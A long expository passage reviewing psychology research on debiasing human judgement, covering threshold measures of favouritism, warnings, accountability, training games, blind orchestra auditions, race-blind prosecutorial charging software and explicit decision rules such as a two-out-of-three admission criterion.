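The thresholds also show whether the panel is too soft on one group, too hard on the other, or both, which a gap between two average ratings can't show. As Decidables' *Threshold and Bias* explains, a judge with a threshold of zero says yes exactly when yes is more likely to be right. If deserving and undeserving people are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, zero is the right threshold. By that standard, the panel is too soft on one group and too hard on the other by the same amount.

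If deserving people were more common in one group, a lower threshold for that group could be accurate, for the same reason that a friend's good record justifies a lower estimate of guilt. In the example, half of each group is deserving, so the panel can't infer anything about what someone deserves from their group.

Axt and colleagues used this method in their honour society experiments. They gave each application a total score of 13 or 14 points, so that half the applicants were slightly better, and paired the applications with photographs at random. In the first experiment, 204 students accepted 76% of the better applicants when the photograph was attractive and 70% when it was not. For the weaker applicants, the figures were 37% and 28%. The average threshold was −0.20 for attractive people and 0.04 for unattractive people, while sensitivity hardly differed. (Roy and colleagues later used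 the same task to compare thirty ways of reducing the bias.)

Another of their experiments shows that people can become more sensitive without becoming less partial to good looks. Participants' sensitivity rose from 0.98 when they saw applicants one at a time to 1.25 when they saw a better and a weaker applicant of similar looks side by side. The gap between the two thresholds stayed about the same, at 0.14 and 0.15 respectively.

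Improving sensitivity can still make outcomes fairer, because it leaves fewer mistakes that could favour anyone. Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination*, give the example of a company with 50 male and 50 female applicants, half of each qualified. The company gets 60% of its decisions right, and three quarters of its mistakes about men help them, while three quarters of its mistakes about women hurt them. As a result, 35 of the 50 people it hires are men. (Axt and Lai put the share of men at 60%, but their error rates imply 70%.) If the company gets 92% of its decisions right and its remaining mistakes are just as lopsided, 27 of the 50 people it hires are men. It would also hire 27 men if it still got 60% of its decisions right but its mistakes were almost balanced, with 55% of those about men and 45% of those about women helping the applicant.

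The method needs a right answer for every case. Axt and colleagues had these answers because they wrote the applications and told participants to weight each qualification equally. Right answers are harder to find in moral cases. An office could use old complaints in which later evidence settled what had happened, though those may not be typical. Or a colleague could write 64 short accounts of someone leaving out a name, with the omission clearly deliberate in half of them once you weigh all the details. The colleague would randomly assign the names of people you like and dislike to the people responsible, and you would decide whether to excuse each one.

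### How small samples mislead

With only 16 people in each category, a single decision makes a noticeable difference. If the panel had accepted 11 deserving people from the liked group instead of 12, the gap between the two thresholds would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.26. Even an unbiased panel would produce a gap of 0.36 or more, in either direction, about three times in ten.

So the 64 decisions in the example are consistent with favouritism but don't establish it. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, the panel would need to judge about 210 people before the gap passed the usual test of statistical significance. Someone who checks several pairs of groups needs even more evidence, because with enough comparisons, at least one will probably look biased by chance.

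Very small samples can also make the formula unusable. If a panel accepts every deserving person in a group, *H* is 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. Axt and colleagues replace a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*n*) and a proportion of 0 with 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of people judged from that group. With 32 people, a perfect record counts as 98.4%. The formula then gives a finite result, but that result depends partly on the sample size.

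Scores for individuals are especially unreliable. Axt and colleagues split each person's decisions into two halves and measured the bias in each. If the halves had ranked participants identically, the reliability would have been 1. It was 0.33 in the first experiment, and the median across their experiments was 0.48. Each bias score is the difference between two thresholds, so it contains the noise in both. Good looks may also sway people only occasionally, in which case the bias can appear in one half of the decisions but not the other.

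The average over 204 students was nevertheless clear, because much of the individual noise cancelled out. An organisation can therefore learn more from pooling its panels' decisions than from ranking panel members by bias. Taking the test once does not show that a person who scores zero is fair, or that a colleague who scores 0.36 is biased. Both would need to judge many more cases for their scores to be reliable.

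## Warnings, training and having to give reasons

Suppose the grants panel learns that it accepts weaker cases from people it likes. It could tell its members about the bias and ask them to be careful, send them on a training course, or require them to explain their decisions. Psychologists call any procedure meant to reduce a bias in judgement *debiasing*. Each of these three has worked in some experiments and failed in others.

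### What a correction requires

Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, describe Ms Green, a partner in a law firm who interviews a young Black lawyer, Mr Jones. She immediately finds him arrogant and less than brilliant, and argues against hiring him. Then she wonders whether his race influenced her. Wilson and colleagues call this problem *mental contamination*, in which a mental process we are unaware of or can't control leads us to a judgement we don't want.

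Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke had set out in 1994 what someone in Ms Green's position would need to correct her judgement. She has to know that race affected it and want to correct it. She also has to know in which direction and how far race shifted it, and be able to adjust her verdict by that amount.

Ms Green is unusual in even wondering. People suspect some biases less than others, and they won't correct for one that never occurs to them. PsyPost's *People readily spot gender and race bias but often overlook discrimination* describes research in which people readily saw unfairness when a set of decisions favoured one race or gender, but often missed it when the decisions favoured attractive people.

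People can also know about a bias without correcting it. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants chose a colour with advice from sources they knew were only 50% reliable. They correctly reported that these sources had swayed them, and that the influence grew when more of the sources agreed with their choice, but they kept following the advice. Doing so did not noticeably reduce their accuracy, so they may have seen no reason to stop.

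Some people don't want to correct biases that involve affection or dislike. Many of the people Cusimano and Lombrozo surveyed approved of believing the best of a friend. According to *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, people who feel that a prejudice is justified may even respond more negatively to others.

Ms Green would also struggle to work out how much race affected her judgement, because she can't know what she would have thought of a white candidate who gave the same answers. A grants panel with hundreds of past decisions can estimate its average bias, but it can't work out from that average how much to adjust its verdict on a particular applicant.

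Finally, someone who catches herself favouring a handsome applicant may choose a remedy that doesn't work. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) asked 902 people which of six remedies would help reduce favouritism towards good-looking applicants. They then tested all six on another 6,292 people, and two helped. Making a plan to ignore the applicants' faces reduced the bias, and a compulsory four-second wait reduced errors in general. Fewer than 1% of the people who made predictions had picked those two and no others.

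### Correcting too much

People who overcorrect for a bias can end up with the opposite one. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of early experiments in which researchers warned people about a misleading influence. Some warnings removed its effect and some changed nothing, while in other experiments people corrected too little or too much. For example, people who have kindness on their minds tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they normally would. If they realise it is on their minds for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than normal. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) produced a similar reversal by reminding people of the earlier task that had put the idea in their minds.

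The same can happen with a friend. Suppose you would rate a stranger's blame for an act at 5 out of 10, but you rate your friend's at 3 because you like her. If you notice this and add one point, you are still too lenient. If you worry about looking partial and add four, you blame her more than you would a stranger.

Overcorrection also makes experiments harder to interpret. If the right score for the friend is 5, and half the participants raise their score from 3 to 4 while the other half raise it from 3 to 6, the average is 5 and the bias seems to have gone, although nobody has given the right answer. Researchers can check whether the ratings became more spread out, as they should if people correct by very different amounts.

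### A warning about liking

In 2022 Konrad Bocian and two colleagues tested a warning about liking bias. Their 792 British participants said whether they agreed with eight statements on social and political questions, such as whether human activity is responsible for climate change. Each participant then saw answers supposedly from someone else in the study. Six of these either matched the participant's own answers or were the opposite.

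Participants first said how much they liked this person. Half of them then read that people tend to like those who share their beliefs, and to judge people they like as moral and people they dislike as immoral. The researchers asked this half to keep such feelings out of their judgement. Everyone then estimated how likely the person was to do eight unethical things, such as pirating software.

| Average moral rating (0 to 6, higher is better) | Shared beliefs | Opposed beliefs | Gap | *d* |
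|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.00 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Warning | 2.80 | 2.43 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The warning cut the gap by more than half. People who read it gave the like-minded person a lower rating and the other person a higher one. Their ratings were also less spread out than those of people who read no warning, so the smaller gap probably isn't the result of large overcorrections and undercorrections averaging out.

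It is less clear whether they corrected by the right amount. Shared views can be some evidence of good character, so the right gap may not be zero. The warning also explained the bias and asked people to avoid it, and the experiment can't show which part they responded to.

People can keep a feeling out of a verdict without getting rid of it. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe an experiment in which mock jurors in an assault case read something unflattering about the defendant, which the experimenters told them to ignore because it was inadmissible. These jurors still thought the defendant more aggressive, but they were no more likely to convict than jurors who had not seen the information.

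### A warning about self-interest

Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, tried a similar approach on people who stood to gain from somebody else's unfairness. Their 688 American participants typed out tongue twisters against the clock. They then learned that they had an error rate of 23.4%, while another participant had one of 12.1%. A third person, the "decider", would divide a penalty of £1 between the two. (The researchers had invented both of the other people, and the error rates.)

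In one version, the decider unfairly took 25p from the participant and 75p from the other person, who had made fewer mistakes. In the second, the decider took 75p from the participant and 25p from the other person, which the researchers counted as fair. Before hearing the decision, half the participants had read about self-interest bias, with instructions to avoid it by asking whether an action breaks a norm such as fairness, whoever benefits.

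| Average moral rating of the decider (1 to 7) | Unfair, but good for the participant | Fair, but bad for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.35 | 3.88 |
| Instruction | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Without the instruction, people considered the unfair decider more moral than the fair one. That preference disappeared when they were given the instruction, and they considered the fair decider slightly more moral, though this difference could be due to chance.

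However, an impartial person should rate the fair decider clearly higher, not equally, because it is wrong to fine the more accurate typist three times as much. We can't tell how much higher, because nobody without a stake in the decision rated the deciders. If outsiders would have rated the fair decider a full point higher, people who had read the instruction were still about three quarters of a point too generous to the decider who favoured them.

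The "fair" decision was also slightly harsh. It cost the participant 75p, while a split in proportion to the mistakes would have cost 66p, so participants who resented it had some reason to.

A later experiment tested the same instruction on 641 people, who read about wrongdoers such as a student who cheated in an exam and a politician who took bribes. The wrongdoers were rated at 3.04 when participants benefited from the wrong and 2.67 when they did not. The instruction did not reliably narrow this gap.

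Lu and colleagues point out that every act in this later experiment was wrong, whereas one of the two decisions in the first was fair. This difference could explain the conflicting results. People who follow the instruction to judge by the norm will rate the unfair decider lower and the fair one higher. That can offset a preference for the person who benefited them without weakening it. When both acts break the norm, following the instruction lowers both ratings, and the preference still shows. If this is right, the first experiment got people to pay more attention to fairness but did not stop self-interest from affecting their judgments.

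### Warnings only work on what they name

Both warnings named the exact bias the experiment was designed to produce. In ordinary life, several irrelevant facts may influence us at once, and a warning may mention the wrong one.

*Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (Axt, Casola and Nosek, 2019) reports seven studies in which more than 7,000 people selected applicants for an honour society. The applicants differed in their looks and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking people to avoid bias based on one of these differences reduced that bias a little (a correlation of 0.095, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2) but had almost no effect on the other bias (a correlation of 0.006). Asking people to avoid many possible biases, or warning them about bias without saying which kind, did not consistently help.

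Asking people to be fair seems to do little to reduce bias. In Axt's *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior* (2017), four well-known remedies each reduced favouritism towards good-looking applicants. Each combined a warning that the applicants differed in an irrelevant way with a request to behave fairly. When Axt tested the two parts separately, only the warning helped. Most people already believe they are being fair, so they may see nothing to change. In the office, reminding someone that they like a colleague may therefore help more than reminding them to treat all colleagues equally.

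A specific warning can fail too, as several did in the contest that Roy and colleagues held to reduce bias towards good looks. One also failed in *Can we reduce facial biases?* (Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues, 2020), in which participants decided ten invented small claims cases, such as a dispute over a damaged stereo. Each file included photographs of both parties, chosen and altered so that some faces looked trustworthy and others did not. In a first test, participants found untrustworthy-looking defendants guilty more often.

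Jaeger and colleagues then taught people about this bias in an experiment with 979 participants. Those who learned about it became less convinced that faces reveal personality, but the faces influenced their verdicts as much as before. Perhaps they could not tell when to apply what they had learned. The evidence in each case was limited and supported both sides to some extent, so a juror who leaned towards "guilty" because of a face could easily believe that the evidence was the reason.

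In a further experiment, 975 people gave a first verdict before seeing the photographs and a final verdict afterwards. Most kept their first verdict, but most of those who changed it did so in the direction the face suggested, and on average the procedure *increased* the bias. Asking for a second verdict may have made people feel that the photograph was supposed to be informative.

### Expecting to explain a judgement

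Instead of relying on warnings, an organisation can make people accountable for their decisions. Psychologists use *accountability* to mean expecting to have to justify one's judgement to someone else. The hope is that people who expect questions will look for the weak points in their own reasoning first.

Bocian's team tested this in 2022 with 376 people in Poland, using the video call in which an actress either copied participants' expressions or kept her face still. Before the call, some participants were told that a researcher would later interview them about how people form impressions of others, and they had to agree to be recorded. The rest were told that their answers would be anonymous and confidential.

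| Average moral rating of the actress (0 to 6, higher is better) | Copied expressions | Kept a still face | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 3.34 | 2.62 | 0.62 |
| Expected an interview | 3.07 | 2.85 | 0.22 |

The researchers concluded that accountability had eliminated the bias. Their results support a reduction, but the remaining bias was 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.53, so it may have disappeared or still have been of medium size. People who expected an interview still liked the actress for copying them, about as much as the others did, but they seem to have given that feeling less weight when they judged her character.

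Lu and colleagues looked for the same effect on self-interest bias in three experiments with 2,239 people and did not find it. In the first, participants in the penalty game had to write down the reasons for their ratings. In the second, they read about wrongdoers such as the cheating student and expected to defend their ratings in a recorded interview. Participants still rated a wrongdoer more highly when they themselves benefited from the wrong (3.10, compared with 2.73), and accountability made no detectable difference.

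In the third experiment, everyone expected an interview, and some participants also had to justify their ratings by norms of justice. Both groups showed the bias, but there was no unaccountable group for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether accountability reduced it. In the later experiment with 641 people, some participants expected to explain how they had reached their ratings and others expected to defend the ratings' accuracy. Neither kind of accountability reduced the bias, with or without the instruction about self-interest.

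Accountability also failed to reduce bias in favour of attractive people. In their comparison of six remedies, Axt and colleagues told about 950 people that researchers would review their choices for errors. These people favoured attractive applicants about as much as those who weren't warned (the difference in bias was *d* = 0.03 in one sample and 0.004 in the other). However, Axt and To cite an experiment in which accountability reduced people's favouritism towards their own group when they were dividing something up.

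### Why accountability works only sometimes

In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly strict conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, because afterwards they mostly defend it. They must not know what their audience thinks, or they will tend to agree with it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. Even then, accountability mainly corrects errors that come from careless thinking. Lerner (2003) later proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or increases it.

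The timing doesn't explain why Bocian's team and Lu's got different results, because participants in both studies heard about the interview or written explanation beforehand. Participants in both studies also didn't know what view the researchers wanted them to take.

Lu and colleagues suggest that people with something to gain already think hard, but in their own favour, so accountability only gives them another reason to build a defence. In the penalty game, people who benefited from the unfair decision did judge it fairer than the others judged the fair one. It would be much harder to justify a high opinion of the actress to an interviewer by saying that she raised her eyebrows when you did. Accountability might therefore weaken only the feelings we can't defend.

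But this explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Good looks are just as hard to defend as a reason for admitting someone to an honour society, yet accountability did not reduce their influence. Self-interest also seems to work largely through liking, as the library experiment suggested. If expecting an interview makes people give less weight to liking, it should have reduced self-interest bias too.

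The setting may matter more. The Polish participants came to a laboratory, where they could easily believe that they would have a recorded interview. Lu's participants took part anonymously online and may have assumed that giving poor reasons would have no consequences. When asked on a seven-point scale how strongly they expected to have to explain their judgements, people who had heard about the interview averaged 5.50, and those who had not averaged 4.61. Many in the comparison group therefore also expected to some extent to be questioned, which would have made any effect of accountability harder to detect.

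Luck may also have played a part. The Polish finding comes from one experiment, and chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two gaps about once in 70 attempts. The experiments that failed to reduce bias involved many more people, but nearly all of them made their judgments online. There is modest evidence that a real interview reduces liking bias, and fairly good evidence that telling people online that someone may check their answers does not reduce other biases.

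Accountability can also do harm, particularly at work, where people usually know what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with the staff of several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead people to emphasise what was socially acceptable to those they answered to, and not always what was most accurate. Hall (2015) mentions research that links accountability to more age stereotyping. If you have to explain your verdict on the missing name to a director who plays golf with the presenter, you may become more lenient and still be able to give convincing reasons.

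### Training with feedback

Training can go further than a warning by letting people make the mistake and then see that they have made it. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games that put players in situations where they were likely to show certain biases. Players then received feedback on how biased they had been, an explanation of the bias and more practice. One of the biases was the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances.

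A single session of a training game with personal feedback reduced bias by about a third or more immediately, and by about a quarter or more at least two months later. An instructional video also helped, but less than the game. The training reduced bias even on kinds of problem it had not covered.

Axt and To describe a later study in which business students who had received this kind of training did better on a case that usually leads people to look only for evidence that fits their first idea. They also report that practice with feedback reduced favouritism towards attractive people, but paying people for good performance did not. In an older study of logical reasoning, training worked only when people both learned the abstract rule and practised on examples.

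This kind of feedback is hard to get for moral judgements. Axt and To mention weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain very well, partly because they find out the next day whether they were right. A manager who decides that the presenter left out the name on purpose may never find out. An office could still train people on old cases where the truth later came out. But the tests of the games dealt mainly with errors in reasoning, so they don't show that players became fairer to people they like or dislike.

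### How long the change lasts

Most experiments on warnings measure their effect within minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether people will remember the warnings when they next judge a friend. Some changes fade quickly. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues published two studies of *implicit bias*, meaning automatic associations that researchers usually measure by how fast people sort words and pictures. All nine exercises they tested on 6,321 people immediately reduced implicit racial preferences, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

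Warnings about a particular bias won't necessarily fade at that rate, because how fast someone sorts pictures is a different measure from the verdicts they reach. The exercise on collective blame described earlier still had an effect after a year. But the picture-sorting result is a good reason not to trust a course that measures its success only at the end of the session.

Basketball referees in the United States provide evidence of a lasting change in real decisions. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers studied professional games from 1991 to 2004 and found that players received up to 4% fewer fouls when their race matched that of the refereeing crew. The finding became national news in May 2007. In 2018, Price, Wolfers and Devin Pope reported that the bias had continued in the seasons after the first data ended, so it had not been disappearing by itself, but that it disappeared after the publicity.

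League officials told the researchers that they had not spoken to the referees about the study or changed their training or incentives, so the referees had probably corrected themselves. They had heard about one specific bias, including its direction and rough size, and knew that the public had heard about it too. The league had already monitored their decisions closely for years, but that had not been enough to remove the bias.

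There was no comparison group of referees who were unaware of the news, so we can't tell what would have happened without it. A betting scandal involving one referee also broke that summer, which gave the others another reason to be careful. A small organisation would find it hard to copy the method because it makes too few decisions to reveal a bias of a few per cent, whereas professional referees call tens of thousands of fouls in a season.

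## Hiding irrelevant facts and fixing the criteria first

People often don't need to know whose conduct or work they are judging, and if they don't know, it can't sway them. Hiding a fact from the people who decide is called *blinding*. It isn't always possible, since a basketball referee, for example, has to see who committed the foul. An organisation can also leave everything in view but fix the standard before anyone looks at the cases, or change which cases people compare. None of these procedures requires judges to notice their own bias or work out how much to correct for it.

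### Playing behind a screen

The best-known example comes from American symphony orchestras. Music directors used to pick most players themselves, largely from the male students of a few teachers, and none of the five top-ranked orchestras had more than 12% women until about 1980. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, describe how orchestras opened up their auditions in the 1970s and 1980s by advertising vacancies and giving committees of players a say, and how most also put up a screen to hide the candidate from the judges.

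Each candidate in a blind round of an orchestra audition has a number, and only the personnel manager can match numbers to names. The candidate plays behind a heavy cloth or a room divider, and the committee members write their ratings next to the number. Footsteps can give away a candidate's sex, so some orchestras roll out a carpet to the centre of the stage. If there is no carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes, and he makes the sound of footsteps himself.

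Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians. Auditions with screens might have attracted different women from auditions without them, so they compared how the same musicians did in both. They found that a screen made a woman more likely to get through a preliminary round (if no semi-final followed) and much more likely to win a final. They estimate that screens explain about a third of the rise in the share of women among new players, and that a larger supply of female candidates explains another third.

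Retellings of Goldin and Rouse's study often leave out its weaker results. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About Orchestras and Blind Auditions* (2017) points out that screens seemed to hurt women in semi-finals, perhaps because committees use different criteria in each round. Goldin and Rouse themselves warned of one persistent effect in the opposite direction and of wide margins of error on some estimates. The study became famous for the claim that screens raised women's chances by 50%, but according to The Japan Times (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out how they calculated that figure. The newspaper calls this a fair criticism, but adds that noisy data don't prove that screens had no effect or that orchestras did not discriminate.

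The study is therefore weak evidence of how much orchestras discriminated. But the case for a screen doesn't depend on that figure, because committee members can't mark a player down for being a woman if they can't tell that she is one.

### Taking race out of police reports

Most moral judgements depend on an account of what somebody did, and it is harder to hide a person's identity in an account than behind a cloth. American prosecutors face this problem because they decide whether to charge a suspect largely from a police report. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe software they built for a large district attorney's office to hide suspects' race. It removes mentions of race, some physical details such as hair and eye colour, people's names, and places. It also removes police officers' names, because prosecutors may remember where an officer works. Labels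 such as "Victim 1" replace the names, so the reader can still follow who did what. The software leaves in "black" when the word describes a jacket, and it leaves in the victim's sex, which can help show whether a fight was one-sided.

The prosecutor reads the redacted report first and records a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor sees the full file, including any photographs and video, and makes the final decision. If it differs from the preliminary one, the prosecutor has to explain why.

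To test how well the redaction hid race, the researchers gave a team member pairs of redacted reports, only one of which involved a Black suspect. This person identified the right report about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A computer model given only the alleged crime would be right 63% of the time, and one given the unredacted report would be right 92% of the time. So the software hid most of the clues to race, but the alleged crime still provided some.

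The pilot had little effect on who was charged. Prosecutors charged 57% of the roughly 400 suspects whose cases had a redacted review, and 52% of the others. For Black suspects the figures were 52% and 56%. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, the researchers found no reliable effect. They had expected this, because the office's earlier decisions showed little sign of racial bias for blinding to remove. The raw difference was large for Hispanic suspects, 68% of whom were charged after a redacted review and 51% without one. But the adjusted figures are too imprecise to show whether redaction affected Hispanic suspects differently, and the researchers had partly inferred who was Hispanic from surnames.

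California has since made race-blind charging compulsory. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, report that prosecutors used a newer version of the software on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on police reports from across the United States, this version missed a name, a mention of race or a description of skin colour in 3.3% of the reports. An earlier version did worse, partly because it sometimes missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman.

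Reports can still reveal a suspect's race even when the software makes no mistakes, because the law doesn't require prosecutors' offices to hide locations. Walia and colleagues estimated how often a computer model could distinguish a report about a white suspect from one about a non-white suspect in the same county.

| Information left in the report | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82% |
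| Everything except what the law says to remove | 70% |
| The same, but without places, hairstyles or eye colour | 63% |
| Little more than the county and the alleged crime | 53% |

The last row is about as low as redaction can go, since a prosecutor has to know the crime and can't avoid knowing the county. An experienced prosecutor may be better or worse at guessing than the model. Walia and colleagues also warn that in a county where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group, prosecutors might assume that every anonymous suspect does too, and treat them all equally harshly.

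A hidden fact that leaks doesn't always bias the decision. *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?* examined American grand juries, groups of citizens who decide whether to prosecute serious crimes. The jurors did not see defendants' race but saw their names, some of which were distinctively Black. It found no sign that the jurors discriminated by race.

Better evidence on charging should come from a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, which Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered in advance. They planned to include about 49,000 cases from five sites, enough for a good chance of detecting a racial gap of under three percentage points in charging rates. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

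### When the hidden fact mattered

Hiding a fact does harm if the fact should have counted. *Justice without Sight?* notes that California's prosecutors may exempt certain crimes from race-blind review, including hate crimes, in which the victim's race may be the reason for the attack. Some clues to race also need to stay in the police report. A victim's exact words may be in a dialect that suggests their race, but a prosecutor who reads a paraphrase could misjudge what happened.

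In the pilot, prosecutors changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases once they saw the full file. They dropped 95 cases they had expected to charge and charged 49 they had expected to drop. The new evidence probably justified many of these changes, so it makes sense to treat a blind verdict as provisional. But the full file also reveals the suspect's race, and the only safeguard then is that prosecutors have to explain any change.

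Hiding who someone is can also remove a reason for leniency. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention that some employers make allowances for weak points in minority applicants' records, which they can't do without knowing who belongs to a minority. Similarly, a panel judging the presenter who left a co-author's name off the plan should know if the presenter had joined the firm a week earlier and nobody had explained how it credits people.

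An office could adapt the prosecutors' procedure like this:

1. Someone who will have no part in the verdict collects the facts.
2. That person replaces the names with "the presenter" and "the co-author", and cuts anything that identifies them but has no bearing on the act. The presenter's record, experience and exact words stay in.
3. A colleague reads the account and tries to guess who the presenter is.
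4. The panel writes down a verdict before learning the names, and explains any later change in writing.

In a small office, the colleague may guess at once who gave the talk, in which case the office needs a judge from outside.

### Details that soften a verdict

Removing irrelevant details can also keep them from making moral judgments less extreme, even when they don't reveal who someone is. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which 2,535 participants read about people who had behaved well or badly. When the descriptions included irrelevant information, participants rated the good people as less good and the bad people as less bad. The effect was more robust for bad people.

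The proposed explanation is that we judge people partly by how closely they resemble a typical good or bad person, and irrelevant details weaken that resemblance. The studies found that the effect did not occur because the details made a wrongdoer seem more human.

This may explain why participants in the experiments on liking thought better of an employee who had altered a job sheet after they learned about her tastes, even when they didn't share those tastes. It may also give our friends an advantage that has nothing to do with affection. When a friend steals something, we also know about their garden and bad knee, whereas the theft may be all we know about a stranger. Whoever prepares the accounts should therefore cut such details from all of them.

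### Setting the standard before seeing the people

Even when people know who did something, they can decide in advance how to judge it. Otherwise, they can choose whichever standard favours the person they prefer. For example, a manager who wants to hire a particular man over a woman can decide that experience matters most if the man has more of it, or that qualifications matter most if his are better.

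According to Roy and colleagues, Uhlmann and Cohen found in 2005 that having people commit to particular criteria before a mock hiring task eliminated gender discrimination. The manager in the example could still prefer the man, but would have to use the weights already written down for experience and qualifications.

### A contest between thirty remedies

Roy and colleagues tested several versions of this idea against many others. They invited researchers to submit ways to reduce bias in the honour society task described earlier, in which people accept or reject 64 applicants and tend to favour the good-looking ones. Each method had to take less than seven minutes, leave the task unchanged and never mention looks, because the organisers wanted methods that might also work on other biases. They received 30 entries, and nine in ten of the teams included someone who had published research on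 stereotypes, prejudice or discrimination.

A remedy could succeed by improving sensitivity (how well people told better applicants from weaker ones) or by narrowing the gap between the thresholds for attractive and unattractive applicants. In the first round, with 11,196 volunteers, nine of the 30 remedies did at least one of these. With so many tests, about three might have succeeded by luck, so the organisers tested 11 remedies on new, paid participants. In this second round, only four worked without making people less accurate.

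| Kind of remedy | Entered | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and advice about bias | 7 | 0 |
| Examples that contradict the stereotype | 7 | 0 |
| Rules that participants made themselves | 5 | 1 |
| Rules that the researchers supplied | 3 | 2 |
| Practice and training tasks | 3 | 1 |
| Self-reflection, such as a mindfulness exercise | 3 | 0 |
| Accountability, such as having to justify a decision | 2 | 0 |

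The warnings were limited because they could not name the bias that the organisers were measuring. But one should have worked anyway, because it told participants about the orchestras' screens and suggested that they cover the photographs with a hand. Doing so would have stopped them from favouring a face, but the group's bias did not change, so most people probably ignored the advice. Most people who do this task think that looks don't affect their decisions and see little reason to cover a photograph, which is why an organisation that wants the photographs hidden should hide them itself.

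The most effective remedy was a rule from Bastian Jaeger and Anthony Evans. It told participants to admit an applicant who met at least two of these three criteria:

- a science grade average above 3.3 (out of 4)
- "excellent" recommendation letters
- an interview score above 80 (out of 100)

Participants practised on three applicants and learned whether they had applied the rule correctly. An applicant with a science average of 3.8, "good" letters and an interview score of 97.5 gets in on grades and interview. An applicant with a science average of 3.1, "excellent" letters and an interview score of 87.5 gets in on letters and interview. Both are among the better applicants, although the rule leaves out the fourth qualification, humanities grades.

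The table compares some of the remedies in the second round.

| Remedy | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Two-out-of-three rule | 80.3% | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Accept applicants who are above average overall | 73.7% | 1.62 | 0.01 |
| Practice with feedback | 69.2% | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| Write your own rule after estimating the averages | 67.4% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
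| A more complicated rule | 64.5% | 0.79 | 0.004 |

With the two-out-of-three rule, people made about 13 mistakes in 64 decisions instead of 21. Practice and feedback alone helped much less, so the rule itself probably caused most of the improvement. The instruction to accept above-average applicants also worked well, but it made people too strict, and they accepted 39% of applicants when they were supposed to accept about half.

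The complicated rule told people to accept applicants with a science average above 3.5 and an interview score above 75, and also those who came "reasonably close" if their humanities average was above 3.5. On a sensible reading of "close", the rule would have produced 70.3% correct decisions. People did worse than that, and worse than people with no rule, so they must have applied it inconsistently or interpreted "close" badly. The threshold gap almost disappeared, but only because people made more mistakes and spread them more evenly between the groups. A panel that checks only whether it treats two groups alike could mistake this for an improvement.

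In the third round, 2,006 Democrats and Republicans judged applicants whose files also showed a party logo. Without a remedy, the threshold was 0.36 lower for applicants from the participant's own party, compared with a gap of 0.08 for looks. The two-out-of-three rule cut the party gap to about 0.07, although it never mentioned politics. Warnings tend to work only on the bias they name, but a rule directs attention to what should count, so nobody has to list every irrelevant fact. The benefits were similar in the fourth round, among 2,162 people who said they had hiring experience.

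All four rounds measured the effect immediately after the remedy. The rule is short, so it should be easy to remember or pin above a desk, but nobody has tested whether people still follow it weeks later.

### From admissions to moral verdicts

Moral questions seldom come with a right answer. In the contest, the organisers had already decided which applicants were better, and the researchers who entered could study the applications while designing their rules. Nobody can design a rule for judging missing names that way. Roy and colleagues also point out that some criteria only look objective. For example, an excellent reference means little if its writer praises everyone.

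So an improvement like the one from 67.8% to 80.3% is not a realistic goal for moral judgements. A better guide is the exercise in which people estimated the applicants' average scores and then wrote their own rule. Their rules made them no more accurate but cut the threshold gap from 0.12 to 0.04. Even this modest benefit was not entirely dependable, because in the third round the same exercise reduced favouritism towards people's own party but not towards good looks. Most of the other exercises in which people set their own criteria had no consistent effect, and one, which told them to rely on a single qualification, reduced their accuracy in the second round.

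Criteria should work best in moral cases if they refer to facts people can check. For example, an office could agree that leaving out a co-author's name calls for a formal complaint if at least two of these are true: an earlier draft included the name, someone had reminded the presenter about it, and the presenter accepted praise for the co-author's part. None of these requires a guess about the presenter's character. The rule will still get some cases wrong. The people who write it can also build their dislikes into it, so they should write it when no case is pending.

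### Comparing cases side by side

Judges can also compare several cases instead of taking them one at a time. Roy and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Iris Bohnet and co-workers in which people showed gender bias when they evaluated job candidates separately, but not when they evaluated them together. This *joint evaluation* may not work on every bias, since in the honour society task it made people more accurate but no less partial to good looks.

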